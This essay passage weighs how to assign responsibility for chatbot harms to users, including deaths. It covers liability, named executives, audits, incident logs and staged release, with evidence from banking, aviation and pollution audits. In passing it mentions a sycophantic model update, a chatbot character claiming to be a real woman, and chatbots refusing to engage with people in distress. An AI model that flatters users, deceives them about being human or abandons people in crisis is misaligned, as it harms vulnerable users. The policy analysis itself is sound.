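Van de Poel and Sand (2023), following the philosopher Robert Goodin, describe a more definite forward-looking duty in *Responsibility beyond Control*. The holder has to satisfy herself that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that it still works, and repair or replace it when it doesn't. She doesn't have to do all the work herself.

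Their example is the director of a public transport company, who must see to it that passengers travel safely. She has to hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. If a freak storm overturns a bus, she may still have fulfilled her duty. She may also have neglected it in a year without accidents, because passengers arriving safely by luck doesn't fulfill it. In the same way, an executive in charge of how ChatGPT answers people who want to stop a prescribed drug could do her job well and still have a user die, or she could neglect it and, by luck, no one would die.

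Van de Poel and Sand think others can fairly assign someone such a duty only if that person knows a workable process and can monitor it and intervene, so that it normally succeeds. People may voluntarily accept duties that others couldn't fairly assign them. A resident who worries about dangerous traffic has no power over speed limits, but she can take responsibility for the problem and run for the council. A new head of safety could likewise accept responsibility for a chatbot before she has the power to delay a launch, if she can reasonably expect to get it. If the company then refuses to give her that power, it can't fairly hold her to the duty.

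Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that people may be right to tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, because they forgive some flaws as part of being human. A tired crisis-line volunteer who misses a hint may deserve more understanding than a company whose software misses the same hint in thousands of conversations, because the company has had time to test the software.

### Four tests

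A duty can be fair and still change nothing. It is likely to affect a company's decisions only if it passes four tests:

- **Power:** the holder can change the product, delay it or withdraw it.
- **Information:** the holder learns about the danger in time to act.
- **Loss:** the holder loses something by failing, such as money, a job or a licence.
- **No way out:** the holder cannot pass the duty on to somebody else.

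The tests about power and information come from van de Poel and Sand's conditions. The tests about loss and passing the duty on are included because the holder may be busy, ambitious or under pressure to launch. A conscientious engineer might act without any threat of loss, but a rule should also work when the holder is less conscientious.

*Receiving credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) cites evidence that people can shift the blame for a bad decision by letting someone else make it, which makes delegation tempting. In the paper's own experiments, delegating also reduced credit, since people received higher rewards when they made a fair decision themselves than when a delegate made it. An executive who keeps a decision could therefore get credit for it as well as blame.

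### Who would pay for a $3 million safeguard?

Suppose that a safeguard costs $3 million and would avert $10 million of expected harm, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Five parties share the liability equally: the company that trained the model, the app company that offers it, the supplier of its filters, the cloud company that runs it and the main investor. If one of them pays for the safeguard, it spends $3 million and saves only its own fifth of the liability,

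$10 million ÷ 5 = $2 million.

Suppose five parties share liability equally for a $10 million harm that a $3 million safeguard would prevent. A party that built the safeguard alone would save $2 million in liability and end up $1 million worse off, so nobody builds it and the harm occurs. All five would gain if each paid $600,000, but each would gain even more if the other four paid. If one party bore all of the liability, it would build the safeguard, because spending $3 million would save it $10 million. Harvard's *Legal Theory* makes the same point about a single person, who will not install a worthwhile safety device if he never has to pay for his neighbour's injury.

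Families cannot always prove that a product did the harm. Let s be a party's share of the liability and p the proportion of cases in which families prove the harm. The party gains from building the safeguard only if

s × p × $10 million > $3 million,

which means that s × p must be more than 30 per cent.

| Party's share of the liability | The party builds if families prove the harm in |
|---|---|
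| 100% | More than 30% of cases |
| 75% | More than 40% of cases |
| 50% | More than 60% of cases |
| 20% | No percentage is high enough |

Families could find it hard to prove 30 per cent of chatbot death cases, since many users were already in danger and some families never find the conversations. Courts could make up for this by awarding more when families do win. If families proved one case in five and the company paid compensation equal to the loss, it would expect to pay $2 million and would skip the safeguard. Awards of five times the loss would raise the expected payment to the full $10 million.

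Economists call the five parties' problem free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) shows that an outsider can control it with incentives under which the amounts members pay or receive need not add up to what the team produced. Here, each of the five parties could owe the whole $10 million. Together they would owe $50 million for $10 million of harm, and the state would have to keep the surplus so that families are not paid five times over. Each party would then have enough reason to build the safeguard. But since one safeguard is enough, each might still wait for another to pay for it.

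Making one party liable is simpler. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed choosing the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. Suppose the model's developer could fix a fault by retraining the model for $3 million, while the app company would have to spend $8 million on filtering the replies. Making the developer liable would achieve the same protection for $5 million less. But the choice depends on the fault. If the danger comes from a character who insists she is a real woman, the app company can rewrite the character in an afternoon, so this test would make the app company liable.

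The calculation treats deaths as costs because a liability rule does. A company has a moral duty to protect its users whether or not doing so saves money, but a rule is of little use if it works only when managers already accept that duty.

### Seven proposals

| Proposal | Power? | Information? | Loss? | Does the duty stay with the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company liability without proof of fault | Yes | Yes | If families can prove the cause | Partly, because of insurance |
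| A named executive signs each launch | If she may refuse | If staff must tell her their doubts | Yes | Yes |
| A safety team can stop a release | Yes | Yes | Little | No, if executives can replace the team |
| Compulsory incident reports and saved logs | No | Yes | If there are fines | Yes |
| Outside audit | If the launch depends on it | With full access | Little, if the company picks the auditor | No, if the company can hide behind the audit |
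| Gradual release by type of user | Yes | Yes | If the law requires it | Partly, because users can give false details |
| Duties on deployers | Over the product, not the model | About users, not training | Little, if the firm has no assets | If contracts cannot shift it |

**Company liability without proof of fault**, or strict liability, would spare families from having to prove carelessness. It also affects how much of a product a company offers. A driver who pays only for accidents caused by carelessness has no financial reason to consider the accidents she might cause by making more trips, as long as she drives carefully. If she pays for every accident, she has to consider whether each trip is worth the risk. Similarly, a company liable for every death its chatbot causes would have to consider whether to sell all-night romantic conversations at all, as well as whether its filters meet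 the usual standard. Strict liability also seems fairer, because it spreads the cost of accidents among the millions of subscribers who benefit from the chatbot instead of leaving it with one family.

Liability is weakest against a small company with many users and little money, which can close down after losing a case. Compulsory insurance would help. The insurer would pay the damages instead of the company, but it would have its own reasons to see the company's test results before setting a premium.

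**A named executive who signs off on each launch** would give outsiders one person to ask. Engineers, philosophers and psychologists in Delft set a similar condition for automated cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) requires at least one person in the design or use of a system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them morally responsible for it. An executive who can't follow the test results would not meet this condition.

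In the economic model in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024), making one person responsible for a project can work better than making the whole team responsible. The project needs effort from at least two people. Their boss sees only whether it succeeds, and she refuses to punish anyone who may be innocent. If she makes the whole team responsible and the project fails, she cannot tell who should have taken charge, so she punishes nobody. The members foresee this, so none of them takes charge. If she names one person and can punish only that person, he has a reason to get the others to help, and the project succeeds as long as they are willing.

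The model requires that nobody else can be penalized. This is uncomfortable, because an engineer who hides a bad test result should not get away with it just because her boss's name is on the launch note. But the model assumes that the boss cannot see who did what. A company with good records could protect staff from penalties for the outcome of a launch and still punish anyone who lied about a test.

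Li and Schnedler also find that naming someone responsible is pointless if another member already has all the power to get the others to act, because real responsibility then lies with that member. If Sam Altman can overrule a head of safety, her signature on the launch note adds little, and he needs to sign it.

**A safety team with power to stop a release** passes the tests for power and information more easily than any outsider. But its members risk much more by annoying everyone who wants to launch than by approving a dangerous model. Executives can also replace the team or decide that an update is too small to need its approval. A veto alone would not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, because the testers had only vague doubts. Requiring the team to approve each launch in writing would work better, because silence would no longer count as consent.

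**Compulsory incident reports and log preservation** would make other duties effective, though they would not themselves prevent harmful replies. In the $3 million example, if saved logs let families prove 35 per cent of cases instead of 25 per cent, a company that bears all the liability would expect to pay $3.5 million instead of $2.5 million, and would build the safeguard. But a company that must report whatever it finds may stop looking, so the law should base the duty on events the company cannot avoid noticing, such as a letter from a bereaved family.

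**Outside audits** are only as effective as the arrangement for hiring the auditor allows. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, a strict one may lose the contract. Executives can also use a clean audit as an excuse by saying that independent experts approved the product. A regulator could prevent both problems by assigning the auditors and leaving the company's liability unchanged.

In *LLMs and mental health*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) propose **gradual release by type of user**. A company could offer a therapy chatbot first to people with mild anxiety, for example, and only later, under continuing oversight, to people with more serious conditions. They argue that a reply may suit most users and still go badly wrong with someone who is psychotic or suicidal, because that person interprets it differently or means something different by the question. So a good record with ordinary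 users is weak evidence of how the chatbot will affect people who are very ill.

Even a small stage of a release can reveal rare harmful replies. If one conversation in 10,000 with a vulnerable user produces a harmful reply, a stage of 30,000 such conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one, and about three on average. The company could then find the problem long before a million conversations, provided that someone checks the replies for harm and not just for popularity. The scheme suits a clinic that knows its patients, but OpenAI doesn't know which adult ChatGPT users are ill. People turned away by a cautious therapy chatbot could also use ChatGPT instead.

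**Duties on deployers** would stop an app company from defending itself by saying it only rented the model. The company should have to test how the finished product handles long conversations and users in crisis before selling it, and the developer should have a separate duty to fix faults that deployers report. If a contract could move all the liability to the smaller company, the developer would lose its reason to act, and the family might be left suing a firm that can't pay.

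### What happened in other industries?

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, starting with banks, after very few people had faced personal consequences for the financial crisis. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes it as a move from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

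Most of the available evidence on the Senior Managers Regime comes from asking bankers. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the trade body UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported a real change in culture and more caution about risk. The survey found less evidence of change among other staff. In a LexisNexis Risk Solutions poll of nearly 200 professionals, 71 per cent thought the regime had a positive effect on the industry, as did 81 per cent of those at very large investment banks (Compliance Monitor's *Investment bankers show support for Senior Managers Regime*). Oxford Law Blogs (2024) also says the regime has made senior managers feel more responsible, but describes a continuing debate about enforcement, culture and whether banks can keep talented staff.

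These surveys are weak evidence. Managers under the regime have good reason to speak well of it, and neither survey compared banks under the regime with similar banks outside it. British banks were also subject to a European cap on bonuses from 2014 until October 2023, so any new caution after 2016 might have come partly from the cap. The cap's effect is itself uncertain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) points out that there was no empirical evidence that limits on pay are necessary or sufficient to reduce banks' risks.

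One case suggests that managers can be prevented from passing their duties on to a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. A supplier had done much of the work. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise that supplier. An executive whose company rents a language model could have the same kind of duty. But the fine came five years after the failure, and we can't tell from it whether other managers became more careful.

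Aviation offers the best-known example of learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake but narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator because pilots had been reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

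The system has received about two million reports, and flying has become far safer since the system started. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved. The number of reports doesn't measure how often something goes wrong, because people choose what to report, and a voluntary system can miss a lot. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. AI companies have an advantage because their software already records the conversations and could identify many incidents without an employee having to report them.

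The best evidence on audits comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The effect of a conversation is harder to measure than smoke, but auditors of chatbot companies would have the same incentive to be more honest if the companies could not dismiss them.

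### What could these duties make worse?

A company could make a named executive a scapegoat by promoting someone ambitious, giving her two days to read the test results and dismissing her when a user dies. The power test is the main protection against this. She should be able to refuse to sign without losing her job, and the launch note should record what she asked for and who refused it. Regulators should punish her only for failing to take reasonable steps, as in British banking. Her signature should not clear the company or any colleagues who misled her. Some unfairness would remain, because the public will remember the name on the note. But at present, the person closest to the failure may be a reviewer who has 11 seconds for each case.

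Liability could also lead companies to **refuse help to people in distress**. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year and prevents 30. If it stopped talking to suicidal people, the ten would live but the 30 it now saves would die, so 20 more people would die each year. The company would still save money, because it pays damages for the ten deaths and earns nothing for preventing the other 30.

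Auditors can reduce this incentive by counting refusals to engage as failures, as well as harmful replies. The clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested reduced both refusals and harmful replies, which suggests that companies don't have to choose between them. A law could also protect companies from liability if they followed a protocol shown in trials to save lives. But that would bring back the question of whether the company was careful enough, which liability without fault was supposed to avoid. So liability without fault seems better suited to cases such as a chatbot claiming to be human, where users lose almost nothing if the behaviour stops, than to conversations with people who are already suicidal.

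Saving logs and looking for incidents means more surveillance of very private conversations, which could stop some people from confiding in a chatbot at all. The law could reduce the intrusion by separating two kinds of record. A company could keep a list of its warnings and how its software responded to them for several years without keeping the messages. It would preserve the conversations only after learning of a death or serious injury, and only investigators or a court could order their release. Families would lose some evidence, because a user might delete a conversation before anyone asked for it. For adults, being able to delete their own words seems to justify that loss.

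Stricter duties might **drive users to less careful products**. Young argues in a discussion of sweatshops that a legal minimum for every employer lets those who want to treat workers decently do so without fear that less scrupulous competitors will undersell them. Similarly, if the same duties apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the public, a careful company loses fewer customers by obeying them. But the law can do little about someone who runs a model on their own laptop, or about an anonymous website abroad.

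How much this matters depends on how many people leave and where they go. Suppose that a safeguard halves the risk for those who stay, while those who leave find a product five times as dangerous as the old one. If a proportion x of users leaves, the average risk, compared with what it was before, is

0.5 × (1 − x) + 5 × x.

This is less than 1 if fewer than one user in nine leaves. A safeguard could therefore do more harm than good if it annoys everybody, but is unlikely to if most users never notice it. Companies could measure how many users leave by first introducing a safeguard for a random group, but they would also have to find out what the users who left did next.

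### Which proposals have the best evidence?

No one seems to have measured how imposing any of these duties on chatbot companies affects the number of deaths. The ranking therefore depends on evidence from other industries and on how well that evidence applies to chatbots.

| Rank | Proposal | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside audit, with auditors the company cannot choose | A randomised experiment with 473 factories | Harm from conversations is harder to measure than smoke |
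| 2 | Incident reports and saved logs | About 50 years of use in aviation | No comparison group |
| 3 | Company liability without proof of fault | Economic theory, and changes that followed lawsuits against AI companies | Those lawsuits also alleged fault, and causation is hard to prove |
| 4 | A named executive | Surveys of bankers and an economic model | Bankers were judging their own regime |
| 5 | Duties on deployers | One fine over a bank's supplier | One case cannot show an effect |
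| 6 | Gradual release by type of user | A reasoned proposal | Nobody has tried it with chatbots in this form |
| 7 | A safety team's veto | Little beyond the argument for it | Executives can replace the team |

Ranking the duties by how much each might achieve would change the order. Company liability could matter more than audits because it gives a company a reason to act on what the auditors find. The safety team's veto is last because there is so little evidence about it, but it could still be the only thing that delays a dangerous launch.

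Legislators could make a duty's effects easier to measure by introducing it in stages. Britain applied its rules on named managers to banks in 2016 but to most other financial firms only in December 2019, so for more than three years only some firms were covered. A law requiring AI companies to name a responsible executive could likewise start with those above a certain number of users. Researchers could then run the same test conversations on chatbots from companies just above and just below that threshold, before and after the law took effect, and see whether the companies with a named executive improved faster.
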